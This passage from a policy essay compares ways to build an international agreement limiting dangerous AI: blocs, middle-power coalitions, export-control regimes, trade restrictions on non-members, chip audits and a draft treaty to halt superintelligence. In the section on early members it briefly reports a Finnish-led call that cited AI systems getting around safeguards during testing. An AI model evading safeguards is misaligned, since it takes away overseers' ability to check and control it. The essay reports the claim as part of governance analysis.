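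The letter's demands are large given how little the American side has promised in writing. Pax Silica's members get access to joint investments and are expected to coordinate export controls, but the arrangement is non-binding, so a government that joins China's framework has not broken any agreement.

### Would two blocs be easier to coordinate?

Two blocs would leave fewer relationships to manage. Among 40 separate states, 780 pairs might need to deal with each other. If those states formed two blocs of 20, led by the United States and China, each leader would deal with its 19 followers and the other leader, making 39 relationships in total. Coe and Vaynman's account relies on something like this, since each superpower could put pressure on its own allies.

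But blocs don't reduce the number of states that could supply, build or release dangerous technology. They only change who is responsible for each state. If a data centre in Malaysia trains a forbidden model, that breaks the agreement whichever bloc Malaysia belongs to.

Rivalry between blocs can also weaken each leader's control over its own followers. Suppose American chips and investment are worth 100 a year to some state, and cooperation with China is worth 40. If Washington asks the state only to police chip exports, and threatens to withdraw the 100 if it refuses, the state will accept any burden up to 100. If Washington also insists that it stop cooperating with China, the state loses 40 and will accept only a further 60 of burden. The demand for loyalty therefore leaves Washington with less leverage for enforcement. The argument is weaker if China would punish the state for policing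 the exports, because the state might then want an exclusive American guarantee.

A better Chinese offer reduces the burden that Washington can demand of a follower. If cooperation with the United States were worth 100 to the follower and cooperation with China were worth 90, Washington could demand a burden of only 10 if it also required the follower not to cooperate with China. A leader that fears losing a follower will also hesitate to punish it, as American officials did with Pakistan during the Cold War.

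Blocs might still work if the United States and China first agreed on controls. Each could then tell its followers that switching sides would not free them from the controls, roughly what a South Korean or Polish government would have heard about nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Without such an agreement, forcing states to choose a side mostly leads them to demand more in return for cooperating.

### Options for the states in between

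Most governments would prefer not to choose between the United States and China, and several have avoided doing so. India and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia, and both have signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains. Malaysia requires permits to send American AI chips on to other countries, but it lets Chinese companies rent computers in its data centres. South Korea cooperates with the United States on chips, while its companies Samsung and SK Hynix run factories in China.

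Some states have received good terms for siding with a major power. The Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The United Arab Emirates later gained access to large numbers of American chips. A poorer state without cheap energy or a wealthy investor could not expect such terms, though one with minerals, like Kazakhstan, might.

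Governments can also build their own models, as Switzerland did. This gives a country a fallback if it loses access to American or Chinese models, but it adds one more jurisdiction that a future limit on releases would have to cover.

More ambitiously, these states could start a coalition themselves. Ireland set a precedent in 1961, when the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted its resolution calling for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, seven years before governments began signing the NPT. Ireland had no leverage over either superpower, but it helped define the agreement they later reached. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the superpowers had to bargain with each other and with the rest of the world.

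In AI, some middle powers have leverage that Ireland lacked. The Netherlands, Japan, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea supply the machines, mirrors, chips and memory on which American AI companies depend. If the world's AI computing power doubles each year, half of it is always less than a year old, so a halt in deliveries would quickly affect these companies even though existing chips would keep working. In theory, these states could together refuse to supply any country, including the United States, that does not accept limits on dangerous AI.

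In practice they are unlikely to try. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and ASML's machines need American components, so Washington could retaliate at once. China could cut off mineral supplies. The coalition would also have to stay united while the United States and China each offered its members generous terms to leave.

Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons, could in principle announce which AI projects they would treat as threats. That would be dangerous, because outsiders can't count AI capabilities as they can count missiles. Rendall and colleagues warn that governments may disagree about the balance of power for this reason. A threat against a harmless project could start the crisis it was meant to prevent.

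Middle powers could make a smaller commitment by pledging that they will stop at some level of capability if the United States and China do, and that they will refuse to host anyone who goes further. They would give up little by doing so while they are behind, and the pledge would answer one of the two leading countries' objections to a cap, that others would overtake them. Its weakness is that the governments with the most promising programmes, perhaps those of France, South Korea and the Emirates, would have the most to lose by signing, and the leading countries would most want those governments to sign.

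## Which institutional designs could hold many AI states together?

A pledge by governments with small AI programmes would be worth more if an institution rewarded them for keeping it. The supplier regimes suggest what governments will accept for decades. Treaties on the ozone layer and chemical weapons add methods those regimes hardly used, such as refusing to trade with countries that don't join.

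### The five regimes compared

| Feature | CoCom | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Missile regime | Australia Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | American allies | Suppliers that apply the guidelines, if all members agree | States with effective controls, if all members agree; some had to give up missiles | States with effective controls that belong to the chemical and biological weapons treaties, if all members agree | Producers or exporters with effective controls, if all members agree |
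| Decisions | Unanimity, even on single sales | Consensus on rules only | Consensus on rules only | Consensus on rules only | Consensus on rules only |
| Legal force | None | None, but a treaty backs its aim | None, and no treaty behind it | None, but a treaty backs its aim | None |
| Precision of the list | Detailed, with constant disputes over civilian goods | Detailed | Two numbers define the strictest category | Named chemicals, microbes and equipment | Measurable performance limits |
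| Exchange of refusals | Little need, since members voted on sales | Yes, with consultation before undercutting | Yes, with a no-undercut rule | Yes, with consultation before undercutting | Yes, but a member may undercut and report it afterwards |
| Rewards for members | American aid at first, then American technology | Shared information and a vote | Shared information and a vote | Shared information and a vote | Shared information, including on some approved sales |
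| Non-members | Embargo on communist states, side deals with neutrals | Full-scope safeguards for reactors and fuel, except for India | Same test for every buyer; adherents welcome | Judged by buyer and use; adherents welcome | No named targets |

All five bodies avoided legal obligations and let any member veto a new rule, and all lasted at least 30 years. A government has little reason to leave a body that can't outvote it. But none of the five used majority voting, so comparing them can't show that the veto is why they lasted. CoCom closed because the Soviet bloc had collapsed, so its closure isn't evidence against its design.

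Controls had the strongest effects where a clear rule covered goods that outsiders could not replace. India ran short of uranium under the full-scope condition, and the Condor missile project ended after European firms lost permission to supply it. The missile regime's 500 kg and 300 km thresholds are as exact as any rule in the table, but they did not stop large drones from spreading once several countries outside the regime could make them.

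Five cases can't prove that any of these features caused the results. Even if each of the seven features were either present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, and the regimes cover at most five of them. Some features also occurred alongside other advantages. The nuclear and chemical groups, for instance, were supported by treaties, but they also dealt with weapons that rival great powers both wanted to keep from spreading.

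Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compare the Wassenaar Arrangement with four agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and conclude that verification is essential. Their main example of an agreement without inspections is the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union joined it but ran a secret weapons programme from 1973 to 1991 that employed more than 50,000 people. The world learned of the programme from two scientists who defected.

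Inspections deserve somewhat less credit than this contrast suggests. Iran was under nuclear inspection when it began its secret programme, and an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002. Inspectors were useful afterwards because they could confirm the accusation and give the UN Security Council grounds for sanctions. An AI agreement would therefore need both inspectors and ways to protect people who report violations.

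### Starting small

Governments can begin an agreement with a few committed states and admit others later. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that the order of admission matters, and that a group built this way can cooperate more deeply than one that starts with every state.

Suppose five states rate the strictness they want in a rule from 0 to 10, and their answers are 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2. If all five start the group together and each has a veto, the rule can't be stricter than 2. If the three states that want the strictest rule start it alone, they can agree on 7. The fourth state may then accept 7 to get the benefits of membership, and it can't weaken the rule later because the founders also have vetoes. The European Union grew from six members to 27 in roughly this way, requiring each new member to adopt its existing law.

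Requiring consensus protects existing rules, but it also lets a new member block stricter ones. This may not matter much for a list of nerve-agent ingredients, which changes slowly. But a fixed limit on the computing power used to train AI becomes weaker each year as algorithms improve, so a reluctant member could undermine it just by refusing to update it.

Adding members seems to have weakened cooperation on trade. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization, which both operate by consensus. Statistical research finds that they increased trade most when they had the fewest members, and that the effect eventually became too small to detect. But the GATT admitted many former colonies almost automatically, without asking for much in return. A group that sets real conditions for joining might do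 better. It could also give members different obligations, so that admitting a reluctant state need not loosen the rules for everyone else.

Most of the states pushing hardest for limits on AI are not the ones building the strongest models. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a call for binding government oversight of frontier models, which 21 countries and the European Union supported. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives as one reason that AI systems had recently got around safeguards during testing. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that the United States and China were not among the supporters. The Netherlands, home to the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, did sign. If these states founded an agreement, they could write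 a strict rule, but it would cover few of the companies that train frontier models.

### Waiting for enough members

A minimum participation rule keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states have ratified it, so a government can commit without fear of being the only one. The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required 11. Those countries had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it limits, so dozens of small consumers could not have brought it into force alone.

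The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, takes effect after five ratifications, including three from members of the Council, according to Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty*. This low threshold suits a treaty on human rights and the rule of law, because a state can protect its own citizens whatever other states do, but a limit on frontier training would achieve almost nothing if only five small states joined it.

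Requiring ratification by each indispensable state avoids this problem but gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. An AI treaty would probably have to name those two countries, since a cap that left out either would achieve little. Naming twenty more would let each of them hold up the treaty to demand concessions.

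These rules are better at reassuring governments than at preventing free-riding. In Barrett's model, an agreement among many states fails when the members would rather carry on without a defector than disband. A clause ending the treaty when membership falls too low doesn't change this, because the remaining members could agree to continue.

### Limiting trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that did not. Governments signed it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989 with 29 countries and the European Community as members. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. A company therefore could not escape the limits by moving its factory to a non-member and selling back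 to members. By September 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

Trade restrictions on non-members become more powerful as a treaty grows. Suppose staying out saves a country 30 a year, but each member's restrictions take away 2. With 10 members, the country loses 20 and stays out. With 16, it loses 32, so it joins and adds to the pressure on the next country. A minimum participation rule can help. If the treaty takes effect only once 16 countries have joined, early members avoid the years when the restrictions are too weak to work.

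The trade limits probably don't fully explain the Protocol's success. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, and developing countries got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to help those countries pay for compliance. China joined the next year and India the year after. Members seldom had to use the trade restrictions, so their separate effect is hard to measure.

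The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade with outsiders. It took effect in April 1997 with 87 members and now has 193. Members may not supply non-members with the most dangerous listed chemicals, and in 2000 they stopped trading with them in a second group that has some commercial uses. American chemical companies had warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, and the US Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect.

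Countries that wanted to keep the option of chemical weapons were harder to bring into the Convention. Egypt, Israel and North Korea still have not ratified it. Syria joined in 2013 because the United States was threatening to bomb it, and then went on using chemical weapons. Trade limits seem to work best on governments that have something to sell and do not strongly want the weapon.

Members must also be willing to enforce the limits. Chemical companies in Montreal Protocol countries benefited when their governments shut out foreign competitors, but Nvidia loses money when the US government blocks a chip sale. The US decision to allow H200 chip sales to China in return for a share of the revenue shows how tempting exceptions are when the buyer is a large customer.

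### Offering technology in return for inspections

Governments can also reward members with the technology itself. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspection are entitled to share in peaceful nuclear technology, and the IAEA, which carries out the inspections, helps them use it. The organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention also supports peaceful chemistry. Wasil and colleagues find such benefits in several of the cases they study and recommend them for AI.

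The reward can help a state build what the treaty prohibits, as the reactor Canada supplied to India did. A state can also take the reward and then leave the treaty. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and kept its reactor.

AI chips raise the same problem, because a country that imports 100,000 of them and then expels the inspectors still has the chips. Rented computing power is a safer reward. If members used data centres in other countries that inspectors already monitor, the owners could cut off their access within minutes. But governments that worry about depending on foreigners would prefer to own the chips, and those governments would be the hardest to attract to an AI agreement.

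### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these methods. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether each state regulates AI to an agreed standard. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export AI chips to them. The scheme could start with a small group of states and expand later.

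The proposal's best idea is that, after a transition period, a state would have to enforce the trade restrictions itself to keep its certificate. Enforcement usually fails because each government leaves it to the others. Under this rule, a government that stopped enforcing the restrictions would risk losing its own market access, so states would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing them.

A similar system already exists for money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks scrutinize transactions with those countries more closely. It listed the United Arab Emirates in 2022 and removed it in 2024 after the country tightened its controls. This is encouraging for AI controls because the Emirates is also a possible route for smuggled chips.

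The import restrictions would be much harder to apply to AI than to CFCs. An official can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but can't inspect a car to find out which AI model helped design it. The members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning imports of products that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, and decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. Restrictions on AI services that customers use directly would be more practical.

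The system needs the large markets to take part, above all the United States, the European Union and China. A government could obtain a certificate and then ignore violations, which would let its companies develop AI faster while keeping their foreign customers. The organisation would check for this by reviewing the country's laws and regulators, but it would mostly leave inspections of companies to the national regulators. This protects trade secrets but makes it easier for a regulator to conceal violations on its government's behalf. The proposal also excludes military AI, so a government could avoid the rules by moving its most dangerous project into the military.

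### A chip agreement

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let only states that pass international checks import the best chips. It would begin with a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique number, then add random audits and records of every change of owner. Later chips would have built-in security features. The agreement needs only the few states that can supply advanced chips or the machines to make them, a major advantage over a treaty that every state must join.

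A supplier that broke the agreement would gain sales, as in any supplier regime, while a buyer would gain the chance to train a dangerous model in secret. Auditors could catch the buyer by sending coded questions to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, because a chip busy with an undeclared training run may answer late. This would show auditors whether a chip was busy, but not what it was computing. The method can't find chips that were never registered, so older chips already in circulation would be a gap for years.

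Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. By then China may be able to supply chips to any country that fails the checks. So China would have to become a member, but its main incentive to join, access to American chips, weakens as its own chips improve.

### A new export-control regime

In 2022, American export-control specialists proposed that technologically advanced democracies create a fifth export-control regime alongside the existing four. Russia's membership obstructs three of those, and their mandates don't cover concerns such as China's growing lead in some technologies or the use of surveillance equipment against dissidents. Members would first write down the controls they had already adopted against Russia, then extend them to other countries and uses. In return, they would trade more easily with each other and be exempt from most American extraterritorial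 controls.

Each member would need laws allowing it to control goods that the old regimes don't list and to treat particular countries differently. Many allies lacked such laws in 2022. Since then, governments have achieved part of this plan without a new organisation by adopting matching national lists, and the United States has granted exemptions to countries that do so.

A formal regime would add a permanent staff and regular meetings, and might make coordination less dependent on who is in office in Washington. But a mandate that included economic rivalry would revive the arguments within CoCom about whether a control protected security or American companies. A member that defected would gain the sales its partners had refused, and the others would have to detect the defection through intelligence, shared licensing records or complaints from competing firms. The proposal also only denies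 technology to outsiders, so it would not limit what the members themselves build.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed recent draft of a treaty limiting AI development comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that could last decades. They think an agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would fail once the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

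The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side can refuse. Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

The draft's limits fit together fairly well. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so at full speed they would take two years to reach the banned level. But that level is far below the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that many regulators have used as a threshold. Switzerland's public model would have been banned, since it took roughly 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, six times the limit. A lower limit leaves a larger margin of safety but requires dozens of governments, companies and universities to comply.

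An executive council would run the draft agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Other parties would have to follow the same rules, and countries that didn't join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If a country kept developing dangerous AI anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually take other steps to disrupt its work.

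A defector would gain a great deal by moving ahead while its rivals stood still. To catch one, the members would track chip production, monitor electricity use, interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and make surprise inspections. The draft's article on governance requires the council to approve surprise inspections by consensus. By itself, that requirement would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites, though each could still watch the other with satellites and spies. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No state has ever requested such an inspection, so nobody knows how well the rule would work against a great power.

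Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and suggest building up to it in stages.

### A framework convention

Singapore has suggested a way to start without agreeing on limits. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in September that it was too late to call for a halt. He asked governments to consider a UN convention on AI safeguards and perhaps a new institution to set technical standards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

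A framework convention establishes principles and regular meetings, and leaves the hard obligations to later agreements. This worked for the ozone layer, where the Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no limits on CFCs but led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. It has worked less well for the climate, where governments have met almost every year since 1995 while emissions have continued to rise. Nearly every country could join such a convention on AI because it would require so little. For the same reason, inspectors would have nothing to check and states would not gain by defecting.

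Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) describes a petition in which more than 200 governments and public figures called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Governments have since issued further declarations, such as the one in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), but have not agreed on binding red lines.

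### Copies that nobody can recall

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no institution can get them back. This is a good reason to control training and release, but later controls can still help. The Montreal Protocol couldn't recall the CFCs in old refrigerators, and some of those gases stay in the air for about a century, but it worked because production stopped and the existing stock slowly broke down.

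Model weights don't wear out, though an old model can become less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it can find. This helps much more against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, since defenders can patch software faster than they can protect people from a pathogen. Scher and colleagues would also limit further training of existing models to 10<sup>23</sup> operations. They concede that if a public model were already dangerous without further training, governments would also need to control its use, which would be far more intrusive.

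### Thresholds that go out of date

If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> in five years. The draft treaty would not require even a report for a training run that small, and 16 H100s could finish it in three days.

Some treaties have fast procedures for changing their numerical limits. If members of the Montreal Protocol can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The change binds all members without new ratifications, normally after six months. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. Both procedures are much faster than those of a supplier regime, which typically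 takes two to four years to change its list.

Faster changes solve only part of the problem, because a limit that kept falling would eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think governments should not monitor those, so they would also ban research that makes AI more capable or makes training harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors could check compliance with such a ban, and cites research on training spread over many sites as an example of work that might undermine an agreement.

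The ban on research is probably the weakest part of the plan. A new algorithm can fit in a short document, and it leaves no trace comparable to a data centre's electricity use. Scher and colleagues argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so inspectors could interview them. Interviews would help less if AI systems did much of the research. The ban would also deter scientists from publishing harmless work if they were unsure whether it was allowed.

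### Intrusive inspections

Inspectors who can tell whether a training run is legal may also learn how to copy it. The United States rejected inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, American officials worried that inspections would expose company secrets and thought that violators could still hide their work. It is hard to address both concerns, because less intrusive inspections protect secrets better but are easier to fool.

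The AI proposals make different compromises between detecting violations and protecting secrets. Belfield's coded questions would reveal almost nothing, but could only detect suspicious activity on known chips. Trager and colleagues would keep foreign inspectors out of most laboratories, so their plan would rely on national regulators. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data for larger runs, but forbid them to take any away. Their approach would detect the most, but American and Chinese companies would resist it more than the others.

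Citizens have reason to worry too, since a system for tracking chips and questioning researchers could help a repressive government. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. That argument is persuasive only to people who already think superintelligence is near. Others would want courts and legislatures to limit what inspectors can demand and how governments use the information.

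### Clubs and cartels

Countries outside a group of suppliers often suspect it of protecting its own industries. Scher and colleagues' draft could face the same suspicion because two countries would decide what everyone else could build. Balakrishnan argued that a lasting system must give every state, including those without advanced models, a meaningful stake.

Some existing organisations share power in ways that reflect differences in capability. The IAEA's board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the other members elect the remaining 22. An AI agency could similarly reserve seats for chipmakers and countries that host data centres. It would still need the United States and China to accept votes they might lose, and neither has shown much sign of doing so.

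Clear entry conditions can also make a club look less like a cartel. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can trade with a country that hasn't joined if they find that it meets the limits and reports its data. A similar clause for AI would be useful for Taiwan, an essential chipmaker that most governments do not recognise as a state. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI.
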